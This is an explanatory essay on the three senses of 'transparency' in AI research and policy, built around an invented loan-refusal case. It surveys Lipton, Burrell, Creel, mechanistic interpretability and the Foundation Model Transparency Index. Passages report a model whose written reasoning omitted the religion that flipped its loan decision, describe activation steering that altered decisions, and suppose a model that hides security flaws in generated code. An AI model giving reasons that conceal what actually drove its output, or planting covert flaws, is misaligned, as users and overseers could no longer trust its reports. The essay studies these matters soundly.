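# Conflicting senses of "transparency" in AI research and policy

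## Three things the word "transparency" refers to

In discussions of artificial intelligence, "transparency" broadly means making AI systems and the organisations behind them open to inspection or understanding. Ethics guidelines, laws and company policies all call for it, but the word can refer to three different things: documents about how a company built and tested a model, a reason for a particular decision, or an account of the computation inside the model. A company can provide any one of these without the others.

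### The refused loan

Suppose a bank assesses a woman's loan application with a large language model, a program that a technology company trained on an enormous quantity of text. The model recommends refusal, and the loan officer follows the recommendation. Three people then ask for transparency, but each wants to know something different. A journalist asks what the developer tested before it sold the model, and how much of that it published. The applicant asks why the bank turned her down. A university researcher asks what computation inside the model produced the recommendation.

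The case is invented and somewhat ahead of practice. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), who work at the Bank of England but write in their own name, note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that lenders do not normally rely on a language model alone to assess credit. They add that established statistical models usually do better on tabular data. But researchers have tested language models on thousands of made-up loan applications, and the results give a fair idea of what the answers could look like.

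The developer publishes a system card, which reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. If the card describes a test on loan applications with the names swapped, and shows equal approval rates across groups, the journalist has her answer. But the applicant has learned nothing about her own file, and the researcher still doesn't know how the network gets from an application to a refusal.

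At least in the United States, the law supports the applicant's question. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a creditor who refuses a consumer must send a notice with the "principal reasons". The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, does not require a particular number of reasons. Her letter might resemble a sample in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), which a language model wrote from a statistical breakdown of a credit decision. The sample gives the estimated risk (70%, against a threshold of 25%), names the length of the loan as the factor that counted most against the applicant, and suggests a term closer to 18 months, which she can act on. It does not describe the developer's testing or explain the computation. In *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the trade association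 America's Credit Unions quotes the official commentary, which says the creditor does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A creditor can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short.

Suppose the researcher finds a pattern in the model's internal values that the refusal depended on, and shows that suppressing it changes the recommendation to an approval. That answers her question, but the applicant still does not know which part of her finances to change, and the journalist still does not know what the developer tested or withheld.

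The questions are therefore separate, though the answer to one can be relevant to another. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that when a lender refuses someone, the applicant has a right to be told why, and the supervisor has an interest in whether the stated reason is the one that determined the decision. Knowledge of the computation would help the supervisor check this. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) adds that a developer may need such knowledge before it can honestly describe how its system works.

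The terms from here on are these.

- **Disclosure** is the publication or supply of information about a model, its data, its testing or its developer's procedures. "Supply" covers information that goes only to a regulator or a customer.
- **Explanation of outputs**, or explainability, is an account, meant for a person, of why a model gave a particular output or how it generally decides. Often a separate method produces it after the fact. That is a post-hoc explanation, and it may not match the computation it describes.
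- **Mechanistic insight**, the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability, is causal understanding of the computation a trained network has learned, obtained from its internals. "Causal" is a demanding word here. It is not enough to find a pattern that is present whenever the model refuses; changing the pattern has to change the refusal.

### Weights, activations and what a developer knows

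A developer can build a model without knowing how it works, so the researcher still has something to discover.

A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic arranged in layers. It converts text into numbers and ends with a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The arithmetic uses a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights, which nobody writes by hand. In training, the developer starts with more or less random weights, has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this over a vast body of text. Google's Gemma 3 12B, the main model in Tripathy and Buckmann's study, has 48 layers and about 12 billion weights, and Google trained it on 12 trillion fragments. Further training then adjusts the weights so that the model follows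 instructions and keeps to the developer's policies.

The weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations differ. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes from the weights as an application passes through the layers. Tripathy and Buckmann allowed the model only two answers, A for approval and B for denial, so it refused an application when the final score for B was higher than the final score for A.

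Anyone who holds the weights can replay that refusal and inspect every multiplication, but no step is labeled "income too low". Training picked the weights because together they reduced the error, without attaching a meaning to any of them. The author of an ordinary credit-scoring program can say what each rule is for. A network's developer can describe the procedure that produced the weights, but that is different from knowing what each weight is for. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the second International AI Safety Report as saying that it is often hard to predict why general-purpose models behave as they do, "even for developers".

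Tripathy and Buckmann's results show that researchers can have full access to a model and still be far from understanding it. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one carried a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. Gemma approved 27.27% of the first group and 27.13% of the second, a gap well within chance. Inside the network, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until shortly before the end. When they multiplied that difference by up to 40 and added it to the middle layers, Gemma denied almost all of 32 applications with white-associated names that it had previously approved. The reverse intervention had much less effect. They then applied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into patterns a person may be able to label, and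 found no pattern that represented race.

They suggest two possible reasons: the information is spread over many patterns, or the autoencoders were too small to isolate it. Either way, they had every number in the model and could not say which parts carried the signal. (The steering result also needs some care. A signal that tips decisions when someone amplifies it many times over has not been shown to tip them in ordinary use, and the near-equal approval rates suggest that in ordinary use it mostly did not.)

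The same gap explains a common confusion about models whose developers release the weights. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) includes disclosure of parameters (weights) in its definition of transparency, while *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) cautions that revealing parameters is separate from explaining how a model operates. Both have a point. Releasing weights is an unusually generous form of disclosure that lets researchers start studying how a model works, but it does not provide the explanation itself.

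### Behavioural testing

Comparing approval rates across matched applications is a form of behavioural testing, which means judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs without looking at its internals. It is an old method for auditing human decision-makers, and for many AI systems it provides the main evidence anyone has.

Testing a model on inputs that differ in one respect can also show that its explanation is misleading. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models synthetic loan applications that varied in this way, and compared the models' decisions and written reasoning. In one pair, given to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version and approved the other, but its reasoning never gave religion as a factor. It treated the same ratio of debt to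 income as disqualifying in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Someone who read only the rejection could not have noticed that religion made a difference. Across 2,500 applications the effect was small, 3.7 percentage points in favour of applicants from minority religions, and the reasoning did cite religion in about an eighth of the responses where the decision flipped. Written reasoning of this kind is text that the model outputs, so it belongs with explanations of outputs, even though it can look like a view of the model's internal workings.

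Behavioural testing is a source of evidence, but the journalist sees none of it until someone reports the results. The developer usually does this, since it can test versions of the model that outsiders cannot access. Her knowledge of the tests therefore depends on what the developer chose to disclose. Arcuschin and colleagues, however, needed only to be able to send in applications and read the replies, and they published their findings themselves.

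Good test results also do not answer the researcher's question, since approval rates in Gemma were nearly equal while activations diverged. They do not fully answer the journalist's question either. According to the safety report that Computer Weekly quotes, benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict risk in actual use.

### Four questions for sorting a use of the word

When a text calls for or claims transparency, readers can usually tell which sense of the word it uses by asking what becomes visible, to whom, in what form, and who can check it.

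| | Disclosure | Explanation of outputs | Mechanistic insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes visible? | The model's data, testing and safeguards; the developer's procedures | The factors behind a decision, or how the model generally decides | The steps of computation inside the network |
| To whom? | The public, regulators, business customers | The person affected, or staff who review the decision | Researchers with access to weights and activations |
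| In what form? | System cards, reports, official filings | A letter, a ranked list of factors, generated prose | Measurements of internal patterns, and experiments that alter them |
| Who can check it? | Someone with the developer's records, or able to rerun the tests | Someone able to run the model on altered inputs | Someone who holds the weights and can repeat the experiments |

The questions help with cases that are hard to classify. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) lists system cards among the tools of explainability. According to the table, they are disclosure. A developer writes them about a whole model before anyone applies, so they cannot explain why a particular applicant was refused.

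It matters to whom AI is transparent. Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people in three groups and asked how well current transparency practices reflect their needs. "Very well" was the answer from 53% of people who build AI products, 49% of those who work on AI policy, and 28% of ordinary users. The researchers recruited through an online platform and their own contacts, so the figures describe only this sample, but the direction of the difference is what one would expect if specialists write most of the material for other specialists.

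The plain-language letter is the hardest to check. The applicant can tell whether the facts it cites about her are true, but not whether they influenced the model's decision. Finding that out takes repeated runs on altered applications, which probably only the bank or its supplier can do. Even then, the answer can depend on the method used. One method keeps only the cited facts and tests whether the model still favours refusal. Another deletes the cited facts and tests whether support for refusal falls away. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two methods can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

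*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) illustrates this with a housing case. A family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars admission under the rules. A language model given the rules explains that the family's assets are too high. This explanation passes the first test because the refusal stands when only that fact is kept. It fails the second because the home would still bar admission if that fact were removed. The explanation is true, but a family that acts on it by reducing its assets will be refused again.

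### The count of 2019

"Transparency" had all of these meanings well before banks began using language models. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents containing ethics guidelines from companies, governments and associations, 88% of them released after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, more than any other principle, followed by justice and fairness in 68.

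That figure counts guidelines that included a principle the reviewers assembled from eight terms, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, though it is often read as a count of the word "transparency". A guideline that asked companies to publish source code and one that asked for reasons in non-technical language would each have added one to the total. The guidelines that recommended more disclosure also differed on what to disclose: some listed the use of AI, others data use, the limitations of a system, its possible impact, or even investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

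The count describes only past guidelines, but people still use the word loosely. Laws passed since then mix the senses, and scholars have drawn finer distinctions than the three used here. In 2023, Mei and colleagues tabulated seven definitions of transparency from seven fields. They complained that policymakers were making vague demands and that practitioners were devising solutions that might not address the concerns behind those demands.

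## How researchers have classified transparency and opacity

Researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying the meanings of "transparency". The schemes are inconsistent with each other, mostly because the researchers were addressing different problems. Some wanted to define when a person can understand a model, some wanted to explain why people often can't, and others were debating what to call a research field. As a result, one scheme can classify a method as a form of transparency while another classifies the same method as an alternative to transparency.

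### Lipton's tests for a model

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) because so many papers called their models interpretable without saying what that meant. He particularly doubted the claim that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable while deep neural networks are not. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from the model. He then split transparency into three quite different properties.

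Suppose the bank used a checklist before it bought a language model. An applicant got one point for each of these: debt payments above 40% of income, a missed payment in the past year, less than a year in the current job, less than two years of credit history, and a loan of more than four times annual income. The bank refused anyone with two or more points.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A loan officer can do that with the checklist in about a minute. Gemma 3 12B, the network in the mortgage experiment described earlier, needs roughly one multiplication per weight for every fragment of text it reads. At one multiplication a second, working nonstop, the officer would spend about 380 years on the first fragment of the application. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so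 limited that a model of that size fails the test however the word is interpreted. The test depends more on a model's size than on its type. A list of ten thousand rules fails it, and a compact network might do better than the list.

*Decomposability* requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The checklist passes until the bank replaces the rule on credit history with a score from a vendor that won't say what goes into it. The officer can work through the list as easily as before, but she no longer knows what one of its parts means. Gemma fails because nobody can say what its individual weights are for. Its inputs, however, are the applicant's own words, and Lipton thinks the usual comparison between linear models and networks overlooks the inputs. Linear models often match the accuracy of networks only after someone has processed the inputs so heavily that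 they no longer mean much. Even a readable weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age and weak immunity.

*Algorithmic transparency* is about the training procedure. For a linear model, a mathematician can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on unseen data. Deep learning has no such guarantee. Oddly, whether the checklist passes depends on how its points were set. It passes if the bank used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that the credit-scoring company FICO chose partly for its interpretability. If a committee made up the rules, there was no training procedure, so the test doesn't apply.

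Lipton points out that a human loan officer fails all three tests. People give one another post-hoc explanations, which he says can be useful and don't reduce accuracy. But he warns that a system optimised to satisfy its audience may produce plausible explanations that mislead. He notes that people do this too, since admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised discrimination. In his usage, the letter telling the applicant why the bank refused her does not count as transparency.

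The scheme also assumes that whoever applies the tests has access to the model. It does not cover the journalist, who wants to know what the developer tested but did not disclose.

### Burrell's causes of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three reasons why people can't see into a system: deliberate secrecy by companies or governments, technical illiteracy, and the way learned models work at scale. The distinction is useful because each cause calls for a different remedy, and the wrong remedy may achieve nothing.

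Disclosure works against secrecy. If the developer ran a test on loan applications and withheld the result, publishing it would solve the problem, as would a regulator with the power to demand it. Neither remedy helps an applicant who can't read what the developer published. If the bank put the code for its five-rule checklist on its website, most applicants would be no better off, even though nothing would be secret and the model is very simple. They need teaching, a plain-language explanation, or an adviser who can read code. More research on the model's internals would only produce more material for specialists.

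Opacity caused by scale differs from the other kinds because it remains even for specialists who have the weights, as the failed search for race inside Gemma showed. Mechanistic insight is the direct remedy. The bank could also avoid the problem by going back to the checklist, though the system could then do less.

The three causes usually occur together in a commercial model, so removing one may reveal another. If a developer releases its model's weights, for example, it ends the secrecy, but outsiders still face the problem of scale. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) have since worked toward a fuller list of causes in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, on the same principle that no single strategy is best for making every system transparent.

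Social scientists have argued for broader concepts of transparency. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, favor "transparency in AI" over the narrower "algorithmic transparency", and Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, treat explainability as one of four facets. The book chapter *AI and transparency* argues that debates about algorithmic transparency have not produced institutions through which civil society groups could control how anyone uses these systems. This is a fair objection to any list of causes and remedies, because disclosure ends secrecy but changes little if nobody who reads the disclosed information has the power to act on it.

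### Creel's three levels

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), sets aside secrecy and illiteracy to focus on systems that are opaque even to the skilled people who build and use them. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where software keeps only 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. If physicists can't reconstruct why the software kept one collision and discarded another, they have reason to worry about what they are missing.

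She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Large climate models often lack it, because programmers have patched them for years with fixes that work but have no theoretical basis. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmologists had relied on two standard software packages for the same calculation, and discovered errors in the code only when a survey team compared the results. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, which no one could detect by reading the program.

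Run transparency is easy to overlook in the loan case. If the bank's software cuts off long applications, it might have removed the part of this one that mentioned a second income. The system card would still be accurate, the model would work as it always does, and a researcher who studied the weights would find nothing wrong. Only a record of what the model received that day would show the mistake.

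Creel argues that a system can have any one of these without the others, which leads to a good criticism of simulatability. Tracing one input to its output isn't enough to understand a model, because some paths are much simpler than others. A program's only easily traced path might be the one that ends immediately in an error message. Understanding a model requires knowing how its parts relate, which lets someone anticipate how it will handle inputs they haven't tried. A small neural network may therefore lack functional transparency even if a patient person can trace every step, because the trace doesn't show how much each neuron contributed to the result.

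Creel and Lipton differ in how they use "transparency" in two ways. Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" covers only the procedure that trains a model, while Creel's "functional transparency" also covers the algorithm the model has learned, which nobody knows. They also classify LIME differently. LIME is a program that explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour on similar inputs. Lipton classes it as post-hoc explanation, the alternative to transparency, while Creel presents it as a method for increasing transparency. They therefore disagree about whether a reason worked out from outside the model counts as transparency.

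### What "mechanistic" means

The meaning of "mechanistic" has also drifted, so talking about mechanisms does not avoid the ambiguity. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word in research on language models.

The narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic" requires a causal account of how a network's intermediate values turn an input into an output. One example is the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", a model can predict "B" because one of its components looks for an earlier "A" while another attends to whatever followed it. This definition excludes behavioural testing and studies that only find a correlation between an internal value and an output. The broad technical meaning covers any inspection of weights or activations, causal or not. In its two cultural meanings, the word refers either to work by members of a particular community or to nearly all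 interpretability research, now that others have adopted the label.

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI around 2020, when most interpretability research concerned image classifiers and relied on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a classification. Critics had begun to doubt those maps, and Olah wanted to distinguish his work on circuits from them. When he and others turned to language models, they entered a field where researchers had been analysing neurons and intervening on them for years. The newcomers often came from outside the discipline, worried that AI might threaten human survival, and published on forums that the established researchers didn't read. The established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools.

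By then the boundary was hard to defend on technical grounds. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community. The guide classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique. They also cite a social media post by the researcher Jacob Andreas, who wondered whether the difference was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". The guide's inconsistency is stronger evidence than the posts they cite, which show irritation better than they show how common each usage is.

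Whether Tripathy and Buckmann's study of Gemma counts as mechanistic depends on the definition. It fits the broad technical definition because it examined the model's activations. It arguably fits the narrow technical definition too, because adding a signal to the middle layers changed Gemma's decisions, though Tripathy and Buckmann did not identify the steps by which this happened. It probably does not fit the cultural definition, because both researchers work at a central bank.

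Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a stricter answer in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They set four conditions, which a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out. An explanation must be about the network itself and not the surrounding software, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out wrong. These conditions are clear, but they may exclude too much. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that a similar requirement, that an explanation cover the whole path from input to output, would rule out most of the field's early work. It would also rule out induction heads, since they account for only one part of the path.

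### "Transparency" as a word for internals

Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, have often used "transparency" to mean understanding a model's internals. The Alignment Forum, a website where much of this work appears, has a single tag for "Transparency/Interpretability", which it defines as the ability of humans or other outside observers to understand a system's decision processes and inner workings. This definition covers both mechanistic work and methods that trace an output to part of an input, but not disclosure by the developer. An earlier version of the entry said that a model "can't tell you why it made that output". Current models readily give a reason, but it may leave out what made the difference, as Claude Sonnet 4's did with the applicant's religion.

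The usage has a longer history in discussions of safety. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, places systems on a spectrum from black box to transparent. It also raises the problem of scale, quoting the observation that some systems are technically transparent but so complex that they might as well be black boxes.

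Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) use "transparent" in a specific sense in the title of *Toward Transparent AI*, their survey of more than 300 works. The survey covers methods for understanding internal structures, which they call "inner interpretability", and excludes methods that study data, inputs or outputs. They chose the inner methods partly because interest in them was high, and partly because they suit certain goals, such as reverse engineering what a network has learned or detecting knowledge that might contribute to deception. They argue for interpretability in general because a model can do well on a test set without having learned an acceptable solution. Tests can miss harmful biases or a deceptive strategy, and may even encourage them, whereas interpretability methods let people search more freely for flaws. This is a serious argument for the research, but it doesn't show that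 the available methods find such flaws, and the survey describes the state of the field as "largely unproductive".

Räuker and colleagues also use "post hoc" in nearly the opposite sense to Lipton. They apply the term to any method used after training. This includes disabling a neuron to see what the network can no longer do, which is the kind of study of mechanism that Lipton contrasts with post-hoc explanation.

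In *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extend the term further, to cover both reading and controlling concepts in a model. To read a concept such as honesty, they give a model prompts designed to bring it out, record the activations, and fit a simple linear model that finds the direction in which those activations vary with the concept. To control it, they alter the model's internal representations, and they report a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The gain is good evidence that they found something that affects the output, but much weaker evidence of how the model arrives at a true answer. Changing a model's behaviour is also different from making its workings visible.

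Zou and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, and they doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle. Yet their method counts as mechanistic in the broad technical sense because it inspects activations. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), groups mechanistic interpretability with saliency maps and probing as approaches to "explainability", and sets representation engineering apart from them.

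### The proposal to start from users

Mei and colleagues, who include Lipton, agree that the word has too many meanings but think the different kinds of transparency can share an aim, which is to let users and other stakeholders decide for themselves whether to trust a system. They say this requires information that is user-appropriate (the person can understand it), user-centered (it helps explain behaviour the person observed when interacting with the system) and honest (true, as complete as necessary, and not intended to deceive).

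The proposal has strengths, and it is hard to think of a better standard for the refused applicant. It gives a reason to reject disclosure that is complete but useless, such as a list of training settings given to someone who wants to know whether the system is safe to rely on. Mei and colleagues call this information overload, and list it with deception among the things mistaken for transparency. They are also wary of explanations based on correlation, because these can persuade people to trust a system without good reason.

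It can work for less obvious risks too, if the user knows enough. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have given those patients low priority. A patient would not notice, but a doctor who was told that asthma had lowered the score would probably see at once that something was wrong.

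There are some risks that no user is in a position to notice. For example, a model might write software for thousands of companies and, in rare circumstances, include a security flaw that looks like ordinary code. Each company sees only its own software, which works, and the people whose data leaks may never have heard of the model. User-centered information is, by definition, about behaviour the user observed, and here the user observed nothing unusual. Even if each programmer received a clear and true explanation of every line they asked about, the flaw would remain. The developer's honesty doesn't help much either, since the developer may not know about the flaw.

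Mei and colleagues could reply that their ideal includes other stakeholders, and they do list managing societal risk among regulators' aims. But a regulator looking for this flaw would need tests across many customers or access to the model's internals, and neither is information about a user's own interactions. If "user" includes everyone with an interest in the system, the criterion no longer helps us choose between the strands it was meant to unify. They also admit that different stakeholders' aims conflict, so no single means can satisfy them all. The proposal therefore seems right as a standard for what to tell a system's users, but too narrow to cover everything transparency is for.

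The table shows which of the three senses each category covers. "Several" means the category covers more than one sense, and "none" means it falls outside all three. The table matches each of Burrell's causes of opacity with the sense of transparency that could reduce it.

| Source | Category | Sense it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Simulatability | Several: whoever can work through a model has both the reason for an output and the computation |
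| Lipton | Decomposability | Mechanistic insight, in part: the parts need a meaning, but no causal test |
| Lipton | Algorithmic transparency | None: it concerns guarantees about training |
| Lipton | Post-hoc explanation | Explanation of outputs |
| Burrell | Deliberate secrecy | Disclosure |
| Burrell | Technical illiteracy | Several: disclosure and explanation of outputs, if in plain language |
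| Burrell | Scale of learned models | Mechanistic insight |
| Creel | Functional transparency | Several: disclosure for the training algorithm, mechanistic insight for the learned one |
| Creel | Structural transparency | Mechanistic insight, where the system is a network |
| Creel | Run transparency | None exactly: the record of a single run is closest to disclosure |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe | "Mechanistic", narrow technical | Mechanistic insight |
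| Saphra and Wiegreffe | "Mechanistic", broad technical | Mechanistic insight, in part: inspection may stop at correlation |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe | "Mechanistic", narrow cultural | None: it identifies a community |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe | "Mechanistic", broad cultural | Several: explanation of outputs and mechanistic insight |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | The four conditions | Mechanistic insight, strictly defined |
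| Alignment Forum | "Transparency/Interpretability" | Several: explanation of outputs and mechanistic insight |
| Räuker and colleagues | Inner interpretability | Mechanistic insight, in part: some methods are only correlational |
| Zou and colleagues | Reading representations | Mechanistic insight, in part: it locates a concept without tracing the computation |
| Zou and colleagues | Controlling representations | None as an aim, though a successful intervention is causal evidence |
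| Mei and colleagues | User-appropriate | Several: a standard for disclosure and explanation of outputs |
| Mei and colleagues | User-centered | Mainly explanation of outputs |
| Mei and colleagues | Honest | Several: a standard for disclosure and explanation of outputs |

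## What disclosure by developers shows

The journalist in the loan case wants to know what the developer tested before it sold the model. Decisions people inside the company made long before she asked mostly determine what she can find out.

### From a test to a system card

Suppose the developer's staff run the name-swapping test on two versions of the model and record the prompts, the version, and every approval and refusal. The first version approves applicants with white-associated names four percentage points more often than other applicants. After more training, the second version has a gap of less than one point, and the company releases that version.

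Someone then decides what goes into the system card. It could include both test results, along with the prompts and code, or only a sentence saying that the company tested the model for bias in lending and found no significant disparity. That sentence would be true, but a reader would not learn that an earlier version had failed, or that the test varied only names, not age or religion.

Developers often publish results without the details needed to check them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined what 13 companies disclosed about their main models. Twelve had published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts that outsiders would need to rerun them. Only four had tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out, partly because a bad risk result may help someone sue, whereas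 a good capability result helps sell the model. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the questions before.

Different readers can use the card in different ways. The journalist can quote it, ask about the gaps and compare it with the card for the previous model. A researcher can repeat the lending test if the developer released the prompts. Otherwise she has to write her own and hope they are similar. The applicant will probably never open the card. The bank can use it to choose a supplier, though it will probably need other evidence too. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises an annual report from Stanford, organisations that can't see how a developer trained a model have to rely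 on observed performance and documented behaviour, and therefore on their own testing.

### Datasheets and model cards

The system card developed from two 2018 proposals. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a standard set of questions about a dataset, such as who collected it, how, and for what purpose. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet of specifications. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that lists a trained model's intended uses and breaks down its accuracy by attributes such as age or sex. One of their examples was a model that detected smiles in photographs, and it is obvious what to report about a model with only one task.

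A general-purpose model has no such list. System cards therefore cover much more, including tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around the model, and the developer largely decides what to include. The contents can shrink from one model to the next. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how its reviewers and automated classifiers detected misuse, and when it warned, suspended or banned users. Wan and colleagues found much less detail on enforcement in the card for o3, a later OpenAI model. They also complain that model cards and technical reports often lack basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture.

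### How the index turns disclosure into a score

Researchers at Stanford and other universities started the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure such differences. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), drew on datasheets and model cards, among other work, to define 100 indicators. Each indicator is a specific yes-or-no question, and each yes earns a point.

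The 2025 edition has 34 indicators on the resources used to build the model (data, labour, computing power), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens after release, such as usage policies and the number of users. One indicator covers the size of the training data, and another covers the company's policy on protecting whistleblowers.

The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit a report with an answer for each indicator. The team compiled reports for six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and settled their 138 disagreements by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional score and could clarify or add to its answers, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

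| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Who prepared the reports | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the team for six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

In 2025 IBM scored highest with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Midjourney and xAI scored lowest with 14 each.

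The average fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures are not comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same and the team made several of the others stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for, so a company that repeated its old answer could lose the point. The Brazilian business magazine Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also advises care in interpreting the drop, and in October 2026 it still treated the 2025 edition as the latest.

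The set of companies changed as well. Nine appear in both editions. Seven of those scored lower, but IBM and Writer rose so much that the nine fell by only about six points on average. The rest of the drop comes from the change in which companies were included. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Transparency scores also depend partly on whether companies cooperate. According to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could include facts the team could not have found, and partly, it seems, because companies that decline to report are less forthcoming anyway.

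The better evidence of decline comes from indicators whose questions did not change, although the answers concern different models. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had reported 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data, then stopped giving a figure. These examples support the conclusion that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts, but not the broader claim of a 17-point fall across the industry.

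### Ten more points for o3

OpenAI scored 35 in 2025. It would have scored 45, ahead of Google and just behind Anthropic, if it had published ten more facts about o3: the supplier of the computing power, the hardware, the length of the final training run, that run's energy use, water use and carbon emissions, the cost of the model, the amount of training data, the languages in that data, and how the company organised the teams.

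If OpenAI disclosed these ten facts, investors would know the cost, and climate policy researchers would have an energy figure that is otherwise very hard to estimate. But nobody would know more about how o3 gets from a question to an answer. OpenAI's staff could collect all ten facts from invoices, logs and personnel charts without examining the model's activations.

None of the 100 indicators covers what computation the network has learned, but three come somewhat close. The first is whether the company describes the architecture in detail, which shows how the layers fit together but not what they learned in training. The second is whether users can see the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, which falls under explanations of outputs. The third, worth one point, is whether the company has released the weights. Releasing them lets outsiders begin to study the computation.

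As a result, the ranking is a poor guide to which models researchers can study from the inside. Writer came second without releasing its model's weights, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released theirs and scored 32 and 26. The university researcher in the loan case would learn more from access to either DeepSeek's or Alibaba's model than from any number of further answers by Writer. The ranking is consistent with the index's definition, since Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information, distinguish it from access to weights, and say that they are measuring companies. But a reader who takes the word to mean understanding of a model's internals will misread IBM's score of 95 as evidence that someone understands its model.

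### Three gaps between disclosure and its aims

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules on disclosing training data tend to fail in three ways. The paper also finds it unclear what several of the index's data indicators should achieve, even though two of the ten authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, work on the index themselves.

The *specification gap* is the difference between a disclosure's purpose and its contents. Shen and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her name and likeness. Existing rules, such as California's law on training data, only require developers to disclose whether their datasets include personal information. If the developer answers yes, she still doesn't know whether the data included hers. To find out, she would need what Shen and colleagues call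 membership access, the ability to submit a piece of data and learn whether the training set contained it. No current policy requires developers to provide this. Shen and colleagues also quote Google's statement under the California law, which covers services from Search to YouTube. In it, Google says that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", but a novelist can't learn from this whether they include her books.

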